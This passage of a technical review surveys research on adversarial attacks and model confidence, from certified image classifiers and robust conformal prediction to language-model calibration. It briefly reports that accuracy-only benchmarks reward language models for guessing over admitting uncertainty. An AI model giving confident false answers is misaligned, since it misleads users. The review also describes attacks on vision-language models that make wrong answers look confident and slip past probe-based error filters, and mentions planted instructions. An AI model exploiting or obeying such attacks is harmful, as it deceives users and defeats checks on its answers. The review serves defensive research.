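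Bitterwolf and colleagues report useful limits on confidence even for kinds of unfamiliar images that the network had not seen in training, without much loss of accuracy on familiar ones. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines such limits with high accuracy and good detection of unfamiliar inputs that have not been attacked. Each limit applies only around the image it was calculated for, and it may be too high to be useful for some images. The limits also cover only false certainty about unfamiliar inputs, so an attacker could still lower the network's confidence on a familiar photograph or raise its confidence in a mistake about one.

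*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that defences with provable guarantees could not yet match the practical robustness of adversarially trained models at the common perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible labels. The engineer gives the network labelled examples held back from training and finds a score threshold that, say, 90% of the true labels reach. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold. The set will include the true label at least 90% of the time, provided the new pictures come from the same source as the held-back ones. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) stresses, but a poor network produces larger sets.

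An attack breaks the guarantee because altered pictures no longer resemble the held-back ones in the required way. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a picture of a dog gets scores of 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox". The set contains "cat" and "dog", so it includes the correct answer. If an attacker shifts the scores to 0.69, 0.16 and 0.15, the top answer is still "cat", but "dog" drops out of the set, and the person who receives it can no longer tell from it that the animal might be a dog.

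Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by allowing for the largest change an attacker could cause in a score. If no permitted perturbation can move a score by more than 0.1, the defender can include every label that scores at least 0.1. The new set will then contain every label from the original set. The set for the altered picture is cat, dog and fox, which includes the correct label but is less informative than the original set.

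The size of the sets depends on how tightly the defender can limit the change in the scores, as *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) shows. If the limit in the example were 0.04 instead of 0.1, the defender could exclude every label scoring below 0.16, and "fox" would drop out. Much of the research has therefore looked for better limits:

- Gendler and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, using scores averaged over noisy copies of the input. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), later work greatly reduced the size of the sets by transforming the scores or changing how the network is trained.
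- *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) calculates the limits with software that verifies neural networks. This extends the guarantee to other ways of measuring a perturbation and to models that predict quantities.
- *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, so the limit follows from that rate and the perturbation budget.

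All these guarantees hold only up to the chosen budget and, like calibration, only on average over many pictures. They cover whether the set contains the true label but not how large the set is. An attacker could still enlarge the set by pushing extra labels above the threshold, which would add work for a reviewer who checks every picture with more than one possible label.

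## Does adversarial training correct overconfidence?

Better uncertainty estimates have done little to make networks robust, but making a network robust could still correct its confidence. Adversarial training makes image classifiers less confident, often so much that they become underconfident. Whether their confidence also becomes better at predicting which answers are wrong depends on the training method and the attack.

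### Inputs that are easy to attack

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link by comparing inputs within individual networks. They used ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each unaltered test image, they used a Carlini–Wagner attack to find the smallest change that altered the network's answer. They then sorted the images by the size of this change into ten equal groups and measured accuracy and confidence in each.

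Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. Calibration error was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack, and was close to zero for the hardest. The exception was ImageNet, where the easiest tenth was fairly well calibrated, perhaps because the training set was larger.

If a tiny change can push an image across the boundary between classes, the image must lie close to that boundary, where a network's confidence should be low. An overconfident network's confidence is too high there. Far from the boundary, nearly all answers are right and confidence is near 100%, which leaves little room for calibration error. A blurred or unusual picture may be both hard to classify and easy to attack, so the correlation between miscalibration and vulnerability doesn't show that fixing one would fix the other.

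Qin and colleagues also trained each network several times and found that the predicted probabilities varied more between runs for easily attacked images. The members of an ensemble would therefore disagree more about these images even before an attack. This doesn't establish the weak form of the claim, which requires more disagreement about the altered versions.

They used the correlation to improve label smoothing, which normally softens every training label by the same amount. Their method sorts the training images into groups by how easily an attack fools an ordinary network, and gives each group its own label for the correct class. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy on held-back images of similar robustness and updates the label:

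new label = old label − rate × (confidence − accuracy)

Suppose the rate is 0.1 and the most easily attacked group has 85% confidence but 70% accuracy. Its label for the correct class falls from 100% to 98.5%, and the other classes split the remaining 1.5% equally. The label keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy. A group that is already well calibrated keeps its label of 100%. Sorting by confidence would not work, because a network is close to 100% confident on nearly all of its own training images.

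Qin and colleagues report that their method calibrates networks better than earlier forms of label smoothing, particularly on data that differ from the training data. They never train the network on attacked images, so their result shows that information about robustness can improve calibration, but not that robust networks are better calibrated.

### Robust networks are often underconfident

Grabinski and colleagues reported in 2022 that robust image classifiers are less overconfident than ordinary ones. However, adversarial training usually makes a network somewhat less accurate on normal images, and a less accurate network ought to be less confident. Ruling out this explanation requires comparing each network's confidence with its own accuracy.

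*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) reports the signed calibration error of 23 robust networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. This error amounts to accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence. Before any attack, it was positive for 21 of the 23 networks and −1 point for the other two. The table gives examples, and its last two columns show this error after attacks that create false certainty or false doubt, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

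| Robust network | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under ordinary attacks | Accuracy minus confidence | After false certainty | After false doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 49.3% | +9 | −6 | +22 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 52.5% | +39 | +29 | +44 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 70.7% | +27 | +20 | +39 |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% | +16 | +7 | +27 |
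| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55.6% | 26.2% | −1 | −28 | +11 |

Lower accuracy cannot explain these gaps. The WideResNet is right on 93% of normal images, but its average confidence is only about 66%. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 is less accurate but more confident, at about 78%. In the WideResNet, adversarial training has replaced overconfidence with greater underconfidence. Its calibration error is at least 27%, compared with 4.60% for the ordinary residual network that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. A temperature below 1 could probably correct much of this underconfidence on normal images.

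The underconfidence probably arises because adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images. A network that gets three in ten of them wrong would have a high loss if it were nearly certain about all of them. Training also makes the network's outputs similar for an image and its attacked versions, so confidence on the original stays low too.

Ledda and colleagues derive a version of this for two classes. Suppose a fraction z of people would label a certain picture "cat", the network gives "cat" a probability q, and an attacker can shift this probability by β in either direction. The attacker lowers the probability of whichever label the picture carries, so the average loss is

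−z × ln(q − β) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − q − β)

Setting its slope to zero gives the best output:

q = z − β × (2z − 1)

If z is 90%, the best output is 90% without an attacker, 82% when β is 0.1 and 74% when β is 0.2. With an attacker, the best output is always closer to 50% than the true probability is, so the robust network's output has higher entropy.

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a training process that has reached equilibrium. It also treats β as fixed, although training changes how far an attacker can shift the output. Ledda and colleagues describe the derivation as a guide rather than a final theory. If everyone agrees that the picture shows a cat, the second term disappears and the loss is lowest at q = 100%. The argument therefore explains underconfidence about ambiguous pictures better than underconfidence about clear ones, which probably make up most of CIFAR-10.

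### Is their confidence harder to manipulate?

Ledda and colleagues argue that robust networks also resist attacks on confidence. To maximize doubt between two classes, an attacker must move the input to the decision boundary, which robust training makes harder. To create false certainty, the attacker must start from a higher entropy and so has to reduce it by more. In their tests, the false-certainty attack made only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4 of the 8 ImageNet networks overconfident on average. They conclude that defenders can rely on existing robust models instead of building a special defence.

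Ledda and colleagues measure each network's resistance by its uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for the same image. The robust ResNet-18 had the second-smallest average span of the CIFAR-10 networks, 0.34, and was also among the least confident before any attack. The smallest span, 0.15, belonged to a network whose design is known to hide its gradients from attackers, so the researchers mark that result as unreliable.

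A small entropy span may be a by-product of underconfidence. Suppose an attacker can move the gap between two logits from 4 to anywhere between 3 and 5. The entropy then ranges from 0.06 to 0.28 bits, a span of 0.22. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 reduces the span to 0.03 bits, but the attacker can reverse the confidence ranking of two images exactly as before. This may be why Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack, which reverses this ranking.

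Robust accuracy also predicted the span only loosely. Two WideResNets of the same size had accuracies of 67% and 64% under ordinary attacks, but their spans were 0.38 and 0.92. Ledda and colleagues also tested six networks on unfamiliar images. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from new classes in CIFAR-100, then attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions. Before the attack, entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 82% to 84% for all six networks. Afterwards, the AUROC was 64% to 68% for five of them and 35% for the WideResNet with the larger span.

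They take the five results as a clear sign of robustness, because the same kind of attack can make an undefended network more certain about every unfamiliar image than about any familiar one. But even without an attack, the robust networks were often poor at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. On handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, the same five networks had an AUROC of only 60% to 78%.

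Engineers can also train a model directly against attacks on its confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) proposes adversarial training on images altered to make confidence as misleading as possible. It also proposes rescaling the confidence scores after training. Ledda and colleagues describe these as the only two existing defences designed for this problem.

### Teaching confidence to fall

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be fully confident in the correct label, however far the attacker has moved the image. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020, teaches it to become less confident as the perturbation grows. With ten classes and a simple linear rule, the training label for a picture of a cat would be 100% "cat" for the original image, 55% at half the maximum perturbation, and 10% at the maximum, with the rest spread evenly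 over the other classes. A system using the network can then reject inputs that receive low confidence.

The claimed advantage is that the low confidence carries over to attacks not used in training. This is plausible for somewhat larger perturbations, because confidence that falls up to the edge of the perturbation budget may stay low just beyond it. But the theorem of Hein and colleagues implies that, if pixel values are unlimited, a ReLU network's confidence cannot stay low at every distance.

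Whether the effect carries over to other kinds of change is harder to predict. Confident predictions can also lie close to inputs that a network is unsure about, as Hein and colleagues found with noise. A fair test of the claim therefore needs an attack that searches for high confidence in a wrong class. An attack that only changes the predicted class may stop at images the network would decline to classify, and so make the defence look stronger than it is.

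The method also makes false doubt easy to create. If training succeeds, any attack that uses the full budget leaves the network unsure.

### Declining to answer under attack

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether adversarially trained networks know when to decline. They trained all networks under the same conditions and changed only the training method. Their main measure, the AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a network both answers and gets wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. If e is the error rate and the AUROC is the chance that a wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a right one, the measure works out as

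AUGRC = e²/2 + e × (1 − e) × (1 − AUROC)

A network can therefore improve its AUGRC by making fewer errors or by ranking them better. The table gives results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, normal | AUROC, attacked | Average AUGRC |
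|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 7.56% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 81.0% | 93.9% | 7.42% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% | 7.38% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6.45% |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT train the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version. They raised accuracy under attack by more than four points over plain adversarial training, but their uncertainty estimates were worse at predicting errors. Averaged over four kinds of data augmentation, IKL-AT had higher accuracy than plain adversarial training but a slightly worse AUGRC, 8.00% against 7.85%.

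Uncertainty separated right from wrong answers better on attacked images than on normal ones, and this high AUROC under attack seems to contradict the concern. A likely reason is that AutoAttack's standard software returns the original image whenever all its attacks on that image fail. The right answers then come from unaltered images far from any decision boundary, while the wrong answers come from altered images, many of which are just across a boundary.

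The results were worse under a second attack that Sournac and colleagues used, a gradient attack with 100 steps that changes every image. With Cutout augmentation, which hides part of each training image, the AUGRC of plain adversarial training was 12.2% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the gradient attack. AutoAttack normally changes more answers than the gradient attack. If accuracy under the gradient attack was at least as high as under AutoAttack, the formula gives an AUROC of no more than 84%, compared with 97% under AutoAttack and 86% on normal images. With an accuracy of 55%, the AUROC would be 78%. An attack that changes fewer answers can therefore do more damage to the uncertainty estimates, so whether robust training appears to preserve them depends on the attack used.

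Even under AutoAttack, the networks could answer few images safely. Three strong methods using AugMix, another kind of augmentation, could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping errors to at most 5% of their answers. IKL-AT classified 55% of the attacked images correctly. It could have answered 58% within the same error limit if its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but it managed 23%.

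Evidential adversarial training, the new method in the table, makes the network output a Dirichlet distribution. During training, an attack searches for the change to the image that most alters the logarithms of the distribution's concentration parameters. The loss then penalises the difference in these logarithms, along with errors on the original image.

Keeping the logarithms of the concentrations stable keeps both the prediction and the total concentration stable. Suppose the concentrations for "cat" and "dog" are 9 and 1, and no logarithm can change by more than 0.1. In the worst case for "cat", they become 8.14 and 1.11, so its probability falls only from 90% to 88%. The total stays within about 10% of its original value. With AugMix, Sournac and colleagues got 87% accuracy on normal images and 56% under attack when they penalised changes in the logarithms, but 92% and 38% when they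 penalised changes in the predicted probabilities.

They also removed the penalty and kept only the loss on normal images. Accuracy under attack fell to 1%, so a Dirichlet output did not by itself make the network robust. But this is weak evidence against the strong form of the claim, because the network classified only 39% of normal images correctly and had evidently trained badly.

Much of the evidential method's advantage over plain adversarial training comes from its higher accuracy. If plain adversarial training had matched the evidential method's accuracy and kept its own AUROC, its average AUGRC would have been 6.3% according to the formula, slightly better than the evidential method's 6.45%. Plain adversarial training also had a higher average AUROC in three of the four augmentation settings on CIFAR-10. Compared with IKL-AT, the evidential method improves the ranking of errors and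 has nearly the same accuracy under attack in most settings.

The evidential method's lead is smaller in some harder tests. When all the methods used predictive entropy as their uncertainty score and faced the 100-step attack, its average AUGRC with Cutout was 8.0%, against 8.5% for the best competitor. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, it classified 27.8% of attacked images correctly, compared with 30.8% for IKL-AT, which also had a slightly better AUGRC. With Cutout, the evidential method had the better AUGRC, at 17.0% against 18.0%.

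### Limiting how fast the outputs change

Adversarial training relies on the attacks used during training. An alternative is to build a network whose outputs provably cannot change faster than a fixed rate L, called its Lipschitz constant. If the input moves by a Euclidean distance d, the list of logits moves by at most L × d. No change smaller than

gap between the top two logits / (√2 × L)

can then alter the answer. With a gap of 4 and L = 10, this distance is 0.28, or about 1.3/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image.

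*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the Lipschitz constant L with the temperature. Temperature scaling divides the gap and L by the same number, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. But a network trained under a tighter limit on L has to learn a different function, with gaps that are large relative to L.

A limit that is too strict causes underconfidence. Suppose pictures of a cat and a dog are 0.2 apart and the limit L is 10. Between them, the gap in favour of "cat" can change by at most √2 × 10 × 0.2 = 2.8. If the network treats both alike, the gap can reach only +1.4 for the cat and −1.4 for the dog, which limits its confidence to 80% even if nobody would ever confuse the two pictures. A very loose limit allows the usual overconfidence. At some value in between, the network is calibrated without any correction.

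The best value of L for training cannot be found by rescaling a trained network's logits. In one experiment, networks trained with different limits were best calibrated at an L of about 32, but a network trained with L = 1 needed its logits multiplied by only about 1.85 to be well calibrated. The L = 1 network was much less accurate, so good calibration required lower confidence.

LiST, short for Lipschitz scaling training, therefore adjusts the limit L during training. After each pass through the data, it finds the best temperature T on held-back images and divides L by T. If L is 40 and the network is overconfident with T = 1.25, the new limit is 32. If the network is underconfident, T is below 1 and the limit rises. In a test, L converged to the same value from four different starting values. The engineer then fixes L and adds the held-back images to the training set.

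Chiron and colleagues report competitive accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with good calibration from the start. Lowering the limit generally makes a network more robust but less accurate, so the calibrated network is not the most robust one available. They can shift this balance by requiring a larger gap for the correct class during training, and the procedure then finds a new calibrated limit. A network can therefore be well calibrated at several levels of robustness, including low ones.

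LiST calibrates the network only on normal images, but its limit also restricts how much an attack can change confidence. With L = 10 and a change of length 0.1, an attacker can move a gap of 4 only to between 2.6 and 5.4, so with two classes, confidence stays between 93.0% and 99.6%.

### Robust answers with unreliable confidence

Most measures of robustness count only whether the answer stays right. Suppose a two-class network is right on 80% of images and no permitted change can alter any of its answers, so its robust accuracy is also 80%. An attacker might still be able to move each confidence anywhere between 51% and 99%. If the attacker sets all the right answers to 51% and all the wrong ones to 99%, the calibration error is 59%. Adversarial training makes it harder to push the correct class's logit below the other class's, but it doesn't determine how far above it the correct logit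 stays.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit this damage for medical images, where a doctor may act on the confidence as well as the answer. Their method works on a finished network and needs no adversarial training. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, as for the ordinary calibration error, and calculates an upper limit on the error in each bin under attack:

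limit = error on normal images + sampling error + L × R

Here R is the largest Euclidean change the attacker may make, and L is the fastest rate at which confidence changes for any image in the bin. The method leaves out images so close to the edge of a bin that an attack could move them into another. With 200 images in a bin, the sampling error is 9.6 percentage points at the 95% level. If the normal error is 4 points, L is 1.5 and R is 0.1, the limit is 4 + 9.6 + 15 = 28.6 points. With 20 images, the sampling error alone would be about 30 points.

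Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical classification tasks with R = 0.1. For vision transformers on data like the training data, the actual error stayed within the method's limit in 90% to 99% of bins, depending on the attack. Two simpler methods use the error measured on attacked images as the limit, and their limits mostly held in between a third and a half of bins. On three tasks where the test images differed from the training images, the new method's limits held less often, and for a residual network they held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

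The limits were also loose. For the two smaller transformers, they differed from the actual error by 32 to 50 percentage points on average. Knowing that confidence could be wrong by up to 50 points is of little use to a doctor, even if the limit is correct.

The limit is also not a strict guarantee, because the method estimates L from the slope of the confidence at the original image, and the slope may be steeper a short distance away. In the earlier example of two networks whose slopes cancel, the estimate would be zero at the starting point, even though a larger change makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong.

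The method has another gap in bins below 50% confidence when there are three or more classes. An attack can change an answer from "cat" at 40% to "dog" at 40% while barely changing the confidence. Accuracy in the bin may then fall sharply, but the formula accounts only for sampling error in accuracy. Above 50%, the answer cannot change unless confidence first drops to 50%, and the method rules out such a drop as long as its estimate of L is correct.

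## Do language models show the same link?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to these logits, so in a sense it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. But it has no logit for whether a whole answer is true, which is what people want to know.

### Three signals of confidence

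The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. An answer of ten tokens at 95% each has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a wordier version of an answer usually gets a lower probability. Researchers often correct for length by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which here gives 95% again.

Even then, this is the probability of a particular wording, not of the claim it makes. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and it would write "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30%, "The capital is Canberra" 20% and "Sydney" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of 40%, but 90% of the answers name Canberra. The 90% still measures only how often the model would give that answer, and it could be just as high for a mistake repeated in most of the training text.

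A second signal is agreement among answers sampled from the same model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, a clear sign that the model didn't know. But similar answers can also all be wrong. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the model always answered 2 or 3. All the samples come from one set of weights, so their spread is closer to predictive entropy than to mutual information and can't separate an ambiguous question from missing knowledge.

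The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure", or hedge with "I think". It generates these words like any other text, so they need not match the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and poorly calibrated on another, and that users normally see only the text.

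### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show why this loss favours a weak form of calibration. If multiplying the probability of every more likely text by the same factor would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 fits this account. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and wording hardly matters. Calibration was worse after post-training, the stage that uses reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant. It is hard to tell from public reports whether newer models show the same decline. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5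 Flash, and found no calibration results.

Good calibration doesn't stop a pretrained model from producing false statements. Suppose its training data doesn't include someone's birthday, and it gives each of 365 dates the same probability. It is perfectly calibrated, but any date it outputs has a 99.7% chance of being wrong, and the sentence looks like any other statement of fact. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

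### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others, it scores 68 on average by guessing the rest and 60 by answering "I don't know" to them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

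They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The guessing model then scores 68 − 32 × 3 = −28, while the cautious one still scores 60.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it got over three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer. When the questions included the scoring rule for errors, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

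The same paper tested a simple use of agreement on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined if they were inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have penalised the method. The paper shows convincingly that such scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't establish how much of the models' overconfidence comes from this incentive.

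### Recent measurements

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The measure was the Brier score, which is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.

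| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with a stated 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean severe miscalibration. A model that is right 60% of the time, with a stated confidence of 60% on every question, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored above 0.25, which no calibrated model can do, so it was certainly miscalibrated. The best models tended to be underconfident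 instead, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

Results on mathematical proofs were also mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 12% to 13% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but over 40% for several older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence, the error was under 1%. Some recent models can state their confidence fairly accurately when asked. These tests don't cover the newer models that all three developers have since released.

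Users rarely ask a model for a probability, and the hedging it offers unprompted is much less informative. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail removed. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in response to 34% of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest as if nothing were missing.

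| | Full question | Detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Share of wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |

The small rise in hedging was within the range of chance. Over all the answers, hedging separated wrong from right with an AUROC of only 56%. Errors rose even though nobody designed these changes to mislead a particular model, and the wording of the answers gave almost no warning. Asking for clarification was a better sign of uncertainty than hedging.

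### Altered prompts and stated confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) describes a search for misleading changes to prompts that lower the confidence models state in their answers to general, medical and legal questions. The tests mainly used Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, with checks on GPT-4o, all now old. Average stated confidence fell by up to 30%. The attacks also changed many answers, in the worst case every answer that had been right. Most of the defences tested didn't help or made things worse.

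The attacks were designed to lower confidence, and answers changed as confidence fell. An attacker can therefore create false doubt by changing only the text, without access to the model's weights. These results don't establish the weak form of the claim, that uncertainty rises on altered inputs, because confidence might not fall under an attack aimed only at the answer.

### Sensitivity compared with uncertainty

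Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the proposed link into a formula. They argue that a model whose answer changes easily when someone rewords the question ought to be uncertain about it. For a question x and rewordings x′ that keep its meaning, they define

sensitivity(x) = average distance between the model's answer probabilities for x and for x′

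score(x) = sensitivity(x) − λ × entropy(x)

where λ sets the weight of the predictive entropy. A positive score means that the answer is less stable than the model's uncertainty suggests. With λ = 1, a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02 give a score of 0.32, and the system should decline. If training changes them to 0.11 and 0.14, the score is −0.03, and it can answer.

The main theorem claims that the score limits the risk of error under the worst rewording:

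worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + L × score + correction

where L is a constant that depends on the loss and the distance. The proof doesn't establish this. It reverses an inequality, and it replaces the worst rewording with the average one. A simple case contradicts the result. Suppose a question is truly ambiguous, with probabilities of 80% and 20% for two answers, and the model gives exactly these probabilities however anyone words it. Its sensitivity is 0, its entropy is 0.50 nats and the correction is 0. With L and λ equal to 1, the theorem limits the worst-case risk to 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, but the real risk is 0.20 and no risk can be negative.

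Using the average also weakens the score as a defence. If one rewording in a hundred changes the answer, an attacker will look for that one, but the four random rewordings that Hiremath and Hiremath recommend will miss it 96% of the time.

According to a second theorem, high scores imply a high calibration error. This can't hold in general if calibration error is measured on ordinary questions, as it usually is. A model that always answers those correctly and with certainty has no calibration error, even if altered questions easily fool it.

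The measurements don't depend on the theory, so they could be sound even though the proofs are not. Hiremath and Hiremath trained models to have lower sensitivity, and higher entropy wherever sensitivity remained high. The table gives their results for question answering.

| Training | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.2% | 61.8% | 14.2% |
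| Standard with temperature scaling | 74.2% | 61.8% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training | 73.1% | 69.8% | 15.7% |
| Both new terms | 74.8% | 73.1% | 5.8% |
| Lower sensitivity only | 74.6% | 70.2% | 7.9% |
| Entropy term only | 74.7% | 68.1% | 6.3% |

According to these figures, each new term improved both robustness and calibration. That would be the most direct evidence of a link in language models, but relying on it would be unwise because the paper names neither the models nor the datasets, so nobody can repeat the experiments. One of its worked examples is also impossible, because it combines 98% confidence with an entropy of 0.02 nats, while 98% confidence implies an entropy of at least 0.098 nats.

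### Confidence that moves while the answer stays fixed

Attacks that reverse the order of confidence without changing any answer work on image classifiers, and they also work on vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed only the picture, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and required the whole written answer to stay identical. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion weights on three sets of questions. The seven confidence signals included the probability of the answer's tokens and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict whether a model's answer is right from its hidden layers.

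On unaltered pictures, the typical confidence signal separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 72% and 83%. Under attack, its AUROC fell to 9% or lower for every combination of model and question set, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. Of the 84 individual results, 83 were below chance (50%), and the other was 52%. In these attacks, the attacker knew which answers were right. Without that knowledge, an attacker still lowered the AUROC of the two signals tested this way to between 26% and 46%.

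The researchers then limited how far the attack could change the probabilities of all the possible next tokens, not just the chosen ones. With a limit of 0.2 nats at each position, on average 62% of the effect on one probe remained. Much of the confidence that such a probe measures is therefore separate from what the model is about to write.

Under attack, a system that declines uncertain answers can be less accurate than one that accepts everything. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered pictures. In the worst case, altering the pictures caused 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers to be accepted. For one model, the attack reduced accuracy among accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%, on a test set where accepting every answer would have given 50%.

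Adversarial training made the probes more resistant to attack but worse on unaltered pictures. In one example, the AUROC rose from 6.1% to 38.5% under attack but fell from 86.5% to 62.9% on unaltered pictures. The researchers trained only the probes, so retraining the whole model might work better.

The attack requires white-box access to the model and a separate perturbation for each picture and question, and the perturbations don't transfer across models. When a second, independently trained model checked the answers, its average AUROC was 65.5% on unaltered pictures and 57.1% on pictures altered to mislead the first model. Its AUROC dropped to 28.7% only when the attacker had white-box access to the checker too. The main results also leave out stated confidence and agreement among sampled answers, so they provide little evidence about the signals that users of a closed model can see.

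### Factual errors and unwanted instructions

All these results concern whether an answer is correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that factual errors also arise on harmless inputs, not only under attack. Much of the work on attacking language models aims to make a model comply with a harmful request or follow instructions planted in a document it reads, rather than give a wrong answer.

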